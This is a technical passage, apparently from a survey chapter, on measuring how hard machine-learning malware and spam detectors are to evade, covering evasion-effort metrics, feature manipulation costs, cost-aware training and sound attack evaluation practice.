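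Hardness of evasion has weaknesses too. One is that it depends on how the evaluator measures change. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding up the sizes of the changes when attackers find it easier to change a few features a lot, and using straight-line distance when they find it easier to change many features slightly. Suppose the five features in the example could take any value between 0 and 1. For a linear model, the straight-line distance to the boundary is the amount by which the sample's score exceeds the threshold, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With the threshold back at 0, the distance is 0.88 for detector A and 1.49 for detector B. B is still harder to evade, but by a factor of 1.7 instead of 4.

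Zhang and colleagues used hardness of evasion to choose features. Ordinary feature selection keeps the features that give the best accuracy, which can reduce the number of features an attacker needs to change. Their method maximises accuracy plus hardness weighted by λ. They chose λ on the training data so that the detection rate without an attack would fall by no more than 1%.

They tested the method on TREC 2007 emails with a linear support vector machine, using between 100 and 400 words and a 1% false positive rate. It detected about as much spam as ordinary selection when there was no attack, and always significantly more under attacks of up to 20 words. But an attacker who knew which words the filter used could still evade it almost certainly by changing up to 20 words, even with a surrogate trained on only 500 emails.

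Results on malicious PDFs, where the classifier had a curved boundary, were less clear. Average detection rates mostly favoured the new method, but the rates varied much more between runs. Against the fully informed attacker, few of the differences were statistically significant, even with ten runs. A curve from a single run could easily have ranked the two methods in the wrong order.

### The area under the curve

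Hardness of evasion and the security evaluation curve may look like different measures, but hardness is the area under the curve. Suppose that the attacker's budget is a whole number of changes. The classifier still flags a sample with an effort of 3 at budgets 0, 1 and 2, so this sample contributes to the curve at exactly three points. Adding up the contributions of all samples gives

D(0) + D(1) + D(2) + … = mean of e(x)

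The sum has to continue until the classifier flags nothing. If the evaluator stops at a maximum budget M, every effort above M + 1 counts as M + 1:

D(0) + D(1) + … + D(M) = mean of min(e(x), M + 1)

An average can hide large differences between classifiers. Suppose an evaluator modifies the same ten samples to evade two models. The samples need 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 changes to evade model P, and 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8 to evade model Q. The mean is 3.0 for both models.

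| Budget | P still flags | Q still flags | Area so far, P | Area so far, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 60% | 50% | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 40% | 10% | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0% | 10% | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 0% | 10% | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 0% | 10% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 3.0 | 3.0 |

At budget 1, Q flags every sample and P misses two. At budget 3, P flags four samples and Q only one. Q has the larger area if the evaluation stops at budget 1 or 2, P has the larger area if it stops anywhere from 3 to 6, and they tie if it continues to 7 or beyond. Each result is correct for its range of budgets, so the maximum budget can decide the ranking. The evaluator should choose that maximum based on the attacker model, before seeing any results.

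The mean is also sensitive to single samples. One sample that needs eight changes raises Q's average, while the other nine need only 2.4 on average. The median effort, which is 3 for P and 2.5 for Q, is less sensitive. If a few samples have infinite effort, the mean is infinite, but the median remains usable.

The better model depends on the attacker's goal and how many changes the attacker can make. If any working sample will do and the attacker can make only one change, P is the worse choice, because two of its ten samples evade detection. If the attacker needs one particular sample to get through and can make three changes, P is better, because it would stop that sample in four cases out of ten.

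Published area scores differ in detail. Demontis and colleagues average the detection rate over budgets 1 to M, leaving out budget 0:

S = [D(1) + D(2) + … + D(M)] / M

This score lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to read, but it still depends on M. With M = 2, P scores 0.70 and Q scores 0.75, while with M = 3, P scores 0.60 and Q scores 0.53. The robustness score in *EXE-Bench* is also an average of this kind, over changed bytes.

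Demontis and colleagues used S to choose the caps on Sec-SVM's weights. They maximised the sum of 0.01 times S and the detection rate without an attack, both measured at a 1% false positive rate. The small factor kept the search from giving up much ordinary detection for resilience.

### Recall lost under attack

Many evaluations report only the detection rate, or recall, before and after an attack. If R₀ is the recall before the attack and R₁ the recall after it, the loss can be absolute or relative:

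- absolute loss = R₀ − R₁
- relative loss = 1 − R₁/R₀

The relative loss equals the attack success rate among samples the classifier initially flagged, as long as the attack never makes the classifier flag a sample it had missed.

In *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning*, Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues (2019) introduced a score called attack severity. Like the relative loss, it is near 1 for a strong attack and near 0 for a weak one. They tested three kinds of classifier on recorded network traffic from seven families of botnet, which are networks of infected computers under an attacker's control. Slightly increasing the duration, bytes and packets of the malicious connections cut the detection rate to about a third of its original level, which corresponds to a relative loss of about 0.67.

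They then retrained the classifiers without the features that the attacker had changed, and the severity dropped to 0, which is a perfect score for the defence. However, all the classifiers' ordinary performance measures fell well below what the authors consider acceptable for an intrusion detector.

Relative loss can therefore favor a classifier that was already poor before the attack. A detector whose recall falls from 95% to 60% has a relative loss of 0.37, while one that falls from 50% to 45% loses only 0.10, although the first still catches more malware under attack. Reporting both recalls avoids this problem. The score should also be reported with the attacker's budget, because a loss of 0.37 after one changed feature indicates much weaker resistance than the same loss after a hundred.

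A later example shows why the formula matters. Barik, Misra and Fernandez-Sanz (2024), in *A Model for Estimating Resiliency of AI-Based Classifiers Defending Against Cyber Attacks*, propose a recurrent neural network, a type of model that processes its input as a sequence. Its recall fell from 0.987 before an attack to 0.632 after it, and they report a severity score of 0.363. The relative loss is 1 − 0.632/0.987, or 0.360, and the absolute loss is 0.355, so neither formula gives the published score, even allowing for rounding in the recall figures.

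Dividing the recall after the attack by the reported precision of 0.9921, instead of by the recall before the attack, does give 0.363, but this may be a coincidence. The reported F1 score of 0.9932 is also higher than both the precision and the recall. F1 combines the two and can't be higher than both, so the three figures can't all have been calculated in the same way on the same test.

The difference between 0.360 and 0.363 is too small to change anyone's view of the model, but it matters when comparing papers, because two papers may use the name "severity" for different calculations. The journal published *Correction* (Barik, Misra and Fernandez-Sanz, 2025) two months after the paper, and anyone who uses the score should check its definition and figures against that notice. The two recalls are safer to quote than the score, and a reader can compute the relative loss from them.

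### Counting queries

For an attacker who sees only the classifier's answers, the number of queries is another measure of effort:

q(x) = number of versions of x submitted, up to and including the first that evades

The evaluator can plot the share of samples the classifier still stops against the number of queries, as for changed features. The area under this curve is the mean number of queries needed to evade the classifier, for the same reason as before.

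However, the number of queries depends on the attack as well as the classifier. If an evasive version of a sample exists, a lucky attacker could submit it first, so the smallest possible number is always one and is not informative. The evaluator instead measures how quickly a particular search method finds an evasive version. Zhang and colleagues point out that the number of trials needed to check every small variation of a sample can grow exponentially with the number of features. Knowing which features most affect the score reduces this number considerably. A high query count may therefore mean only that the evaluator used an inefficient search.

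Query counts also leave out the size of the change. One attack might need 20 queries and 50 changed words, and another 500 queries and 5 changed words. An evaluator can fix a limit on the changes, plot the results against queries, and then repeat the test with another limit. The attacker's work on a surrogate model requires no queries to the target, so a transfer attack may have a query count of 1 after weeks of preparation.

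Leaving failed attacks out of the average query count can make a weak detector look strong. Suppose an evaluator stops each attack after 500 queries. Against detector R, half the samples evade after 10 queries and the other half never do. Against detector S, every sample evades after 50 queries. Averaging only the successful attacks gives 10 for R and 50 for S, which makes S look five times as resilient even though every attack on it succeeds. If each failed attack counts as 500 queries, the averages are 255 for R and 50 for S.

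## Putting a price on each change

Detector B looked four times as hard to evade as detector A because the attacker had to remove four features instead of one. But suppose feature 1 records a function the malware relies on, and removing it means rewriting part of the program, which takes 10 units of effort. Features 2 to 5 are leftover pieces of text that take 1 unit each to delete. Deleting all four lowers A's score only from 4 to 2.5, so the attacker has to remove feature 1, and evading A takes 10 units. Deleting the same four pieces lowers B's score by 4.8, which is enough to evade it with 4 units of effort. Measured by effort, A is harder to evade than B.

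Real features also differ in this way. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that ready-made tools can add sections to a Windows program automatically. Removing an imported function requires the source code, which a criminal who rents malware from its developer may not have. For some features, even the size of a change is unclear. Rosenberg and colleagues ask whether it is a smaller step to replace a call that writes a file with one that reads a file or with one that writes to the Windows registry. The first replacement changes the operation and the second mostly changes the medium, and no common scale measures both.

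Straight-line distance has the same fault as counting, because it treats one unit of any feature like one unit of any other. Counts are still common, however. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (2025), for example, reports attack success rates against Android detectors for budgets of 10 and 20 changed features.

### The attacker's cost function

The usual starting point for pricing changes is a cost function from Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*. For original features x and altered features x′, it is

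c(x′, x) = a₁|x′₁ − x₁| + a₂|x′₂ − x₂| + … + a_d|x′_d − x_d|

where aᵢ, the manipulation cost of feature i, is the price of changing that feature by one unit. All the prices are above zero. Setting every price to 1 gives back the plain count of changed words in an email. The smallest value of c that gets a sample past the classifier is what Lowd and Meek call the minimal adversarial cost. It is the minimum evasion effort e(x) with prices in place of a count, so a security evaluation curve can use it as its budget without any other change.

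Their example is a spammer whose original email makes the best possible sales pitch. Any edit weakens the pitch, and deleting the product's name weakens it more than deleting most other words, so that deletion gets a higher price. The price here measures lost sales. For malware, it would more often measure the work of making the change. An evaluator who combines the two has to decide how many lost sales equal a day of programming.

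Prices also change which weights in a linear model are dangerous. The earlier bound on the number of changes used the largest weight. With prices, it becomes

e(x) ≥ (s(x) − t) / max(|wᵢ|/aᵢ)

because each unit of cost can lower the score by at most the largest ratio of weight to price. For detector A, the largest ratio is 0.5, from features 2 and 3, so evasion costs at least 8. For detector B it is 1.2, and evasion costs at least 3.33. The true costs, 10 and 4, are a little higher because the attacker can't remove a fraction of a feature. A designer who knows the prices should therefore keep the weights on cheap features small. A large weight on an expensive feature does little harm, which means that perfectly even weights are the wrong target when prices differ.

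If features can take any value, the cheapest attack on a linear model changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to price. Lowd and Meek prove that an attacker who sees only the model's verdicts can get as close as desired to this minimum cost, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, they prove that the attacker can get within twice the minimum cost if all prices are equal.

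Unequal prices also make the evaluator's work harder when features are yes-or-no. With equal prices, removing the features with the largest weights first always gives the cheapest attack. With unequal prices, removing the features with the highest ratio of weight to price first can cost more than necessary. Against detector A, an attacker using this method removes features 2 and 3, still has a score of 3, and then has to remove feature 1 as well. The total cost is 12, although removing feature 1 alone would have cost 10, so an evaluator using this method would overstate A's resilience by a fifth.

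The cost function assumes that raising a feature costs the same as lowering it, and that the cost of two changes is the sum of their separate costs. Both assumptions are often false for software. In the attacks by Pierazzi's team, for example, one piece of copied code could add many features at once.

### The model robustness score and feature selection

Katzir and Elovici used manipulation costs to compare whole classifiers. They formally define resilience for systems that fuse information from several sensors, and they model the attacker's budget and the cost of manipulating features. Their model robustness (MRB) score measures the relative resilience of different models. A relative score can help a buyer choose between two detectors, but a vendor can't use it alone to work out what an attack would cost.

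Katzir and Elovici also proposed two algorithms that use the budget and the manipulation costs to choose a classifier's features. One keeps only features that the adversary cannot realistically modify. The other lets the designer control how much accuracy to give up for resilience. They tested the approach on their behaviour-based malware classifiers, using a large collection of malicious and legitimate programs that was up to date at the time. They concluded that choosing features with the adversary in mind can produce more resilient classifiers, and that ensembles resist manipulation better than single models.

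The algorithm that keeps only unmodifiable features leaves the attacker nothing to change, whatever their budget, but too few such features may exist. The botnet detectors that Apruzzese's team tested became too inaccurate to use once they lost the features that the attacker had changed. Gimenez and colleagues consider this strategy pointless for detectors that examine files without running them, because an attacker can at least partly alter almost any feature these detectors use by adding useless sections or calls to the program.

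Features recorded from a running program are probably harder to alter, since many of them reflect the harmful behaviour itself, but attackers can still change some of them. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an earlier attack of theirs that changed the sequence of system calls a malicious program makes while keeping the program working. A list of unmodifiable features is therefore a judgement about what current tools can change, and someone has to review it when the tools improve.

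Adjusting the trade-off between accuracy and difficulty of evasion avoids an all-or-nothing choice. Zhang's team made a similar trade-off for spam filters, but measured difficulty by the size of the changes needed to evade the filter. A selection algorithm that uses prices can keep an accurate feature that is expensive to alter and drop an equally accurate one that is cheap to alter, but whether it chooses correctly depends on the prices.

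### Where the prices come from

In their survey, Rosenberg and colleagues object that nobody has a numeric measure of how hard a feature is to modify, so evaluators have to rely on experts' subjective opinions. They give Katzir and Elovici's paper as the example; Elovici also co-wrote the survey. They consider the right metric an open question, but suggest that once such a measure exists, evaluators should combine it with each feature's influence on the classifier instead of looking for the smallest change.

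The objection is serious because the prices can decide the result. Evading detector A costs whatever it costs to change feature 1, and evading detector B costs 4 as long as feature 1 isn't the cheapest to change. An expert who prices feature 1 at 3 will recommend B, and a colleague who prices it at 5 will recommend A, though both prices could be reasonable. A vendor who sets the prices after seeing the weights could make either detector win.

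Going back to counting changes does not solve this, because counting gives every change a weight of 1, which is itself an opinion that few malware analysts would defend. It is more useful to ask how much the result depends on opinion and whether evidence can replace some of it. Three lines of work have tried to reduce that dependence. One asks experts for rough categories, another derives limits from data, and the third learns from examples of attacks.

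### Rough categories in tree training

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) require less input from the expert in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*. For each feature, the expert assigns an increase and a decrease separately to one of four cost categories: negligible, low, medium or high. The categories are relative, so the expert doesn't have to estimate an amount of money. The expert considers what the attacker would have to pay for the change, whether the attack would still work, and whether the change would attract attention. Each direction needs its own category because, in malware, removing a useful library has a higher cost than adding a redundant one.

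The case study is spam links on Twitter, using 186,526 malicious and 236,146 legitimate tweets and 25 features. Most of the features describe the chain of redirections between the link in a tweet and the page where the victim lands. Using more domain names costs little, but using more of the servers that host the harmful pages costs a lot, because spammers rent them from "bulletproof" companies that ignore complaints. Only three features have a high cost both to increase and to decrease. One is the total geographic distance the chain covers. Spammers use hijacked machines wherever they find them, so they can't easily shorten the distance to match that of a legitimate chain.

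To use the categories in training the trees, Chen and colleagues turn each one into a limit on how far the attacker can move a feature, with wider limits for cheaper changes. A decision tree normally chooses each test by trying many thresholds on many features and keeping the one that best separates the two classes. For every possible threshold, Chen and colleagues' algorithm also finds the training samples that the attacker could push across it. It assigns these samples, one at a time, to whichever side makes the split worse, then scores the threshold on the result. Checking every combination would take too long, since just 20 samples can be assigned in about a million ways.

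In a small example from the paper, one threshold separates six samples perfectly, but two of them lie so close to it that an attacker can move them across, which leaves four correct. Another threshold misclassifies one sample from the start, but no attacker within the limits can move any sample across it. The algorithm chooses the second threshold because it gets five of six right with or without an attack.

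To measure the result, Chen and colleagues define an adaptive attack cost. It follows Lowd and Meek's function but has separate prices for raising and lowering a feature. The prices are inversely proportional to the training limits. The limits for their model M2 are 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 and 0 for the four categories, on features scaled from 0 to 1, so the prices are 1, 2, 4 and infinity. An attacker with full knowledge of the model uses an exact solver to find the lowest-cost evasion. The average cost is 0.010 for an ordinary boosted ensemble and 0.106 for M2, which is 10.6 times as high.

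M2 wrongly flags 4.09% of legitimate tweets, and the ordinary model 0.89%. Lowering the ordinary model's threshold until it also flagged 4.09% would have closed part of the gap in attack cost. The models also differ in size, with 150 trees in M2 and 30 in the ordinary one. The absolute cost is still low. A cost of 0.106 corresponds to moving one negligible-cost feature by about a tenth of its range, or one medium-cost feature by less than 3% of its range. If a few extreme samples stretch the range, a tenth of it may be a big change. All these costs are for changing feature values, not for producing a working spam campaign.

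Preparing for a stronger attacker didn't always help. When Chen and colleagues widened M2's limits in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.32 for the lowest-cost category, accuracy fell from 96.54% to 93.85% and the evasion cost fell from 0.106 to 0.034. Wide limits probably leave the algorithm with few useful splits. Even with expert categories, the designer therefore still has to try several sets of limits and measure each one.

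### Limits taken from the data

A second way to reduce the expert's role is to let the data set the limits. In 2021 Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, applied this to adversarial training, in which the designer trains a neural network on samples altered to fool it. The usual method allows any change δ whose length is at most ε. Their method requires instead that

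‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε

where Ω is a table of weights. If only the diagonal of Ω has entries, each feature simply gets its own price. The other entries make it possible to charge for combinations, so that a change which breaks the normal relationship between two features costs more than one which preserves it.

They compared several choices of Ω. Two give the widest limits to the features that matter most to the verdict. Others use the covariance of the features, which describes how they vary together, in either all the training files or only the legitimate ones. The last is an expert's mask that allows changes only to the three EMBER feature groups that had been seen to change when attacks added bytes to a Windows program.

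Erdemir and colleagues tested the networks on 9,000 sets of real altered Windows programs, keeping the average size of the training changes roughly equal. Every non-uniform choice stopped more attacks than the uniform limit. The covariance of legitimate files came closest to the expert's mask except at the largest size tested. The results below are for malicious PDFs, against an attack that adds, removes and swaps objects.

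| Training | Accuracy without attack | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.52% | 11.1% |
| Adversarial, uniform limit | 97.64% | 87.4% |
| Adversarial, limit from legitimate files | 97.83% | 92.9% |

Compared with the uniform limit, the non-uniform limit cut the share of successful attacks from 12.6% to 7.1% without reducing accuracy. Adversarial training itself accounted for 76 of the 82 percentage points of improvement over standard training.

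This is good evidence that equal limits are wasteful, but it doesn't measure how difficult each change is. Covariance shows which changes look typical, and typical changes need not be easy. A feature may hardly vary among legitimate files just because nobody has had a reason to change it, and an attacker might change it in seconds. Importance is an even worse guide to difficulty, since a feature that strongly influences the verdict can be either trivial or impossible to alter. The mask did well because its expert knew which attacks were coming, which Erdemir and colleagues acknowledge by calling it the best case. An expert who had to guess might have done worse than the covariance-based limits.

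### Learning fragile features from attacks

Gimenez and colleagues set no budget for changes. Like Nasr's team, they argue that a large change serves a malware author as well as a small one. Their attacker can apply any transformation from a fixed set as often as necessary. This is equivalent to setting a price of zero on every transformation in the set and an infinite price on all others.

Against this attacker, a detector is safe if the available transformations can only increase its features and its score never falls when a feature increases, because the attacker then can't lower the score. Few standard features meet the first condition. For example, a feature that records a character's share of a program's text can fall even if deleting text is hard, because adding text without that character lowers its share. Gimenez and colleagues selected by hand 40 features that an attacker without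 the source code should find difficult to reduce, while EMBER has thousands of features.

Their framework ERDALT tries to learn such features instead. The designer supplies malicious programs before and after an attack, and the difference in their features shows what the attack can do. Suppose the attacker replaces a call to the Windows function CreateFile with an equivalent call to CreateFileEx. The CreateFile count falls by 1 and the CreateFileEx count rises by 1, so neither count is reliable alone, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT's first layer learns weighted sums of the original features that no attack in the examples can reduce, and the layers above it produce a score that never falls when those sums rise.

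The same example shows a weakness in pricing features one by one. An expert might reasonably put a high price on removing CreateFile, because a program that can't create files may stop working, but the attacker avoids that price by substituting another function. It therefore makes more sense to price actions than features. If a single edit costing 2 removed features 2 to 5 together, evading detector B would cost 2 instead of 4, and a list of separate feature prices would not show this. Chen and colleagues discuss earlier work that prices actions, in which the attacker either spends a budget on rules that each have a cost or moves through a graph whose links carry the cost of each transformation.

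According to Help Net Security's *New framework aims to outsmart malware evasion tricks* (2025), ERDALT did better in tests than adversarial training or hand-picked features alone, though it still lost some accuracy. The article quotes Aditya Sood, a security executive at the network company Aryaka, who regards ERDALT as one more layer of defence, not a foolproof solution.

ERDALT partly answers the objection to expert judgement by replacing opinions about difficulty with records of what attacks did, which anyone can check. But somebody still has to choose the attacks. The guarantee holds only if the attacker's transformations have a finite number of possible effects and the designer knows all of them during training. ERDALT doesn't protect against transformations missing from the examples, which amounts to assuming that attackers can't use them. Gimenez and colleagues accept this and call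 the method empirically robust, not certified. In tests on Android malware, *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024) found that training on realistic attack samples helped only under certain conditions, and that the model's architecture and the structure of its features had a large influence.

### Testing a ranking under other prices

None of these methods produces a measured price, so an evaluator should check which conclusions still hold when the prices change. This is easier because multiplying every price by the same number leaves a ranking unchanged, so only the ratios between prices matter. Raising a price also never lowers the price of the cheapest evasion, because every possible attack then costs the same or more.

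The most informative figure is often the break-even price, at which two detectors are equally hard to evade. Detector A is harder to evade than B whenever feature 1 costs more to change than features 2 to 5 together. An expert may be unsure whether feature 1 costs 8 or 12 but confident that it costs more than deleting four pieces of text, which is enough to rank the two detectors.

With more features, the evaluator can ask for a price range for each one. Suppose feature 1 costs between 8 and 12, and each of the others between 0.5 and 1.5. Evading A then costs at least 8 (at the lowest prices) and evading B costs at most 6 (at the highest), so A is harder to evade at any prices within these ranges, and no further test is necessary.

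Wider ranges may not settle which detector is harder to evade. If feature 1 costs between 5 and 20 and the others between 0.5 and 2, evading A can cost as little as 5 and evading B as much as 8. The evaluator can then draw many random price lists and count how often each detector costs more to evade. If every price is equally likely across its range and independent of the others, A is harder to evade in about 98% of lists. But an expert who underestimates the price of one cheap feature may well underestimate them all. If the four cheap prices always move together, the figure drops to 95%. Either result supports choosing A, provided the report also gives the ranges.

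Chen and colleagues published enough results to try this on real classifiers, scoring the same models under four price lists. List 1 sets prices of 1, 2, 4 and infinity for the four categories. List 2 sets 1, 2, 3 and 3, so the attacker can change the three high-priced features that list 1 rules out. Models C1 and C2 come from an older training method that sets the same limit for every feature.

| Model | Limits in training | False positive rate | Evasion cost, list 1 | Evasion cost, list 2 |
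|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.89% | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| C1 | Equal, 0.03 | 5.49% | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| C2 | Equal, 0.05 | 7.27% | 0.133 | 0.109 |
| M1 | Four categories, 0.08 to 0 | 2.05% | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| M2 | Four categories, 0.12 to 0 | 4.09% | 0.106 | 0.078 |
| M6 | Medium and high merged, 0.09 to 0.03 | 2.65% | 0.104 | 0.090 |

M2 produced the 10.6-fold increase, but it does only slightly better than M6 under list 1 and clearly worse under list 2. M6 also has fewer false positives, so it is the better choice unless the buyer is sure that the attacker cannot change the high-cost features.

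The comparison between M1 and C1 depends even more on those three features. M1 is ahead of C1 under list 1 but well behind under list 2. The lower medium price, 3 instead of 4, could reduce M1's cost by at most a quarter, to 0.074. If both averages cover the same samples, the rest of the drop to 0.051 must come from letting the attacker change the high-cost features. Chen's team say spammers could change two of these by using cheaper servers or fewer harmful pages and accepting a lower profit, so an infinite price for those two is hard to defend.

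M6 is 13% to 30% harder to evade than C1 under all four lists, and has half the false positives. This ranking is fairly reliable, but the reason for it is less clear because M6 also used a better training algorithm. On four other datasets, with equal limits for every feature, that algorithm alone raised the distance needed for evasion by an average of 25% over the older method. The prices may therefore explain little of why M6 is harder to evade.

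C2, which had no price information in training, is harder to evade than all 19 models trained with prices, whichever price list is used, but it wrongly flags 7.27% of legitimate tweets. Training with prices has its advantage at lower false positive rates, where an operator would want it, though even M6's rate of 2.65% would be too high for many products.

The published results for the third and fourth price lists call for caution. The third list's prices are 1, 1, 2 and infinity, and the fourth's are 1, 2, 2 and infinity. No price is higher on the third list than on the fourth, so evasion should never cost more under the third. Yet for all 23 models, the published average cost is equal or higher under the third list. Swapped labels or averages over different samples could explain this. Checking that costs never fall when prices rise takes a few minutes and can catch such problems before publication.

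All four lists also keep every feature in the category the experts first gave it, so an evaluator can't use them to find a feature in the wrong category. To test for that, the evaluator would move each doubtful feature up or down one category and run the solver again.

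## Running the attacks and counting the results

A successful attack proves that the attacker can alter a particular malicious file, with a given amount of effort, so that it gets past the classifier and still works. An attack may fail because the search was too short, badly set up or aimed at the wrong target, so a failure doesn't prove that the classifier is hard to evade.

Let ê(x) be the lowest cost at which any attack in the test got sample x past the classifier, and e(x) the sample's true minimum evasion effort. Then

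e(x) ≤ ê(x)

so measured resilience is an upper bound on true resilience. Another attack, or a longer run of the same one, can lower ê(x) but never raise it. Only a certificate limits e(x) from below. The inequality also depends on the attacker being able to produce the altered sample. If an attack changes only feature values and no working file has those values, ê(x) can be too low.

Before publishing a result, an evaluator can first run several attacks, then adapt them to the defence, raise the budget and the number of queries until the results level off, confirm that the altered samples still work, and finally set every model to the same false positive rate.

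### Several attacks, adapted to the defence

*Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* shows how much the results depend on the choice of attack. It tested neural networks that detect Android malware from 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests a certain permission. Two of the defences below, AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA, train the network on altered malware. PAD-SMA also does this, and adds a second network to detect signs of alteration. The figures are the share of malicious apps that evaded detection when the attacker could change any number of features.

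| Attack | AT-rFGSM | AT-MaxMA | PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-ℓ1 | 79.96% | 32.76% | 69.14% |
| CW | 68.36% | 65.37% | 36.82% |
| σ-zero | 85.95% | 92.56% | 79.64% |
| σ-binary | 99.45% | 96.62% | 94.56% |

AT-MaxMA looks like the strongest of the three against PGD-ℓ1 and the weakest against σ-zero. An evaluator who used only PGD-ℓ1 would have concluded that it stopped two thirds of the attacks, but σ-binary, the study's new attack, evaded it nearly every time.

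All four attacks follow the gradient, the rate at which the model's score changes with each feature. This leads to fractional values, such as 0.3 of a permission, which the attack then has to round to 0 or 1, and rounding can undo the evasion. The σ-binary attack minimises the model's score plus a term proportional to

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

where δᵢ is the change in feature i and σ is a small constant. Each term of the sum is 0 for an unchanged feature and close to 1 for a clearly changed one, so the sum approximates the number of changes and still has a gradient to follow. The attack then rounds the features one at a time, largest change first, and stops as soon as the model accepts the app. This rounding method alone makes a big difference. With it, the older CW attack evaded an undefended network every time, while the better of two earlier methods gave 49.45%.

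Two implementations of the same attack can give different results. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on image classifiers, scoring each by how close its results came, across all budgets, to the best that any attack had achieved. The attack APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, a gap they attributed to details such as the number of restarts. An evaluator using the second library would have measured much higher resilience for the same model.

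The evaluator should run every attack on every sample and, for each sample, record the successful attack that took the least effort. Suppose two attacks each get 40 of 100 files past a detector, with 10 files in common. An attacker with both tools gets 70 files through, so the evaluator should report a success rate of 70% rather than the 40% each attack achieves alone.

The attack also has to target the whole defence. PAD-SMA blocks an app if either of its two networks flags it. With the σ-binary attack, 3.32% of the apps evaded detection when the attack targeted only the first network, and 94.56% did when it targeted both at once. In an earlier evaluation, each of 15 gradient-based attacks had a success rate below 16.55%, even with no limit on changes to the apps.

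The 3.32% success rate depends on how the evaluator counts. If the second network only sets suspicious apps aside for further analysis, and the evaluator leaves those apps out of the count, the same attack has a success rate of 100%, because every remaining app evades detection.

### Searching until the results level off

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, propose six automatic warning signs for attacks that follow gradients:

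- The gradient is zero, or the software can't compute it.
- The score jumps about when the sample changes very slightly, so the gradient is a poor guide.
- The attack found an evasive version during the search but returned a later one that fails.
- The score was still falling when the search stopped.
- The altered sample evades a stand-in model but not the target.
- The attack fails even with no limit on the changes.

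The four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks contained the third error. To test for the fourth, Pintor and colleagues compare the best score ten steps before the end of the search with the best score at the end. If at least 1% of the total improvement came in the last ten steps, the search needs more steps or larger ones. Two published defences had been tested against attacks of only 7 and 10 steps.

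The sixth sign applies to malware only if the evaluator lifts the rules about which features can change as well as the budget. An attacker who can change an image without limit can turn it into any other image, so an evasive version certainly exists, and a search that doesn't find one is faulty. But if a malware attacker can only add features, for example, the search may fail because no evasive version exists.

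Passing all six checks doesn't prove that a model is robust. Pintor and colleagues compare them to software tests, which can catch known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none.

Attacks that query the detector also need enough queries. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) measured the success of their own attack and an older one, AdvDroidZero, at several query limits. They used 100 malicious Android apps and two detectors, DREBIN and its hardened version, Sec-SVM.

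| Queries | AdvDroidZero, DREBIN | AdvDroidZero, Sec-SVM | DroidBreaker, DREBIN | DroidBreaker, Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 15% | 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 16% | 29% | 96% | 95% |
| 30 | 27% | 31% | 96% | 95% |
| 40 | 31% | 33% | 96% | 95% |

AdvDroidZero's success rate against DREBIN was still rising after 40 queries, so 31% is clearly too low an estimate of what the attack can achieve. Its success rate against Sec-SVM had nearly levelled off at 33%, yet DroidBreaker evaded the same detector 95% of the time with 10 queries. A flat curve shows that more queries would add little to that particular attack, but a better attack could still succeed.

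### Altered samples that no longer work

These success rates include apps that the attack broke. Scano and colleagues checked whether altered apps could be rebuilt and installed, ran without fatal errors, and made the same monitored calls to Android functions as the originals. Of 50 apps that AdvDroidZero had altered, 42 ran properly and 28 also made the same calls. On an older dataset, AdvDroidZero's success rate against DREBIN was 84%. To allow for broken apps, Scano and colleagues multiplied this rate by the average share of working apps, which reduced it to 48%. This assumes that apps that evade detection are as likely to work as the rest. DroidBreaker's success rate fell much less, because 46 of its 50 apps passed the checks.

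They also reran the software that Pierazzi's team had used to evade Sec-SVM. The original version built only 4 of 100 apps for DREBIN and none for Sec-SVM. After one repair every app installed, but none of the 50 they tested would run. After a second repair all 50 ran, and 32 made the same calls as the originals, according to the paper's table (its text gives 38). Successful installation is therefore very weak evidence that an app still works. Sec-SVM is still vulnerable, since DroidBreaker with full knowledge of the model evaded it every time, changing 6.2 features on average.

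Comparing one run of the original malware with one run of the altered file isn't enough to show that its behaviour was preserved, because malware often behaves differently from run to run. *Tarallo* (2025), a study of attacks on detectors that watch programs run, ran the original and altered malware five times each. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), the researchers ran every original twice and set the tolerance so that 99.5% of the originals matched themselves across the two runs. By that standard, over 91% of the files from their own attack, MalGuise, kept their behaviour, compared with under 50% for an earlier attack. *PhantomCall* (2026) set a separate tolerance for each sample, based on two runs of the original. Of 1,706 altered files, 147 (8.6%) failed this check, and 83 of those made fewer than 20 system calls even though both runs of the original had made more.

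Counting a broken file as a failed attack is fair but slightly overstates the classifier's robustness, because a real attacker would throw the file away and try a different change. If there is enough sandbox time, the evaluator can test each candidate during the search and let the attack continue after a broken file.

### Equal false positive rates

Before attacking, the evaluator sets each model's threshold on separate legitimate samples so that all models have the same false positive rate and a lower threshold isn't mistaken for better design. Ponte and colleagues did this at a rate of 1% for most of their detectors. The σ-binary study did not equalize the rates, as its results show. The last three columns of those results give the share of apps that evaded detection within each limit on changed features.

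| Defence | False positive rate | Up to 10 | Up to 50 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13% | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |
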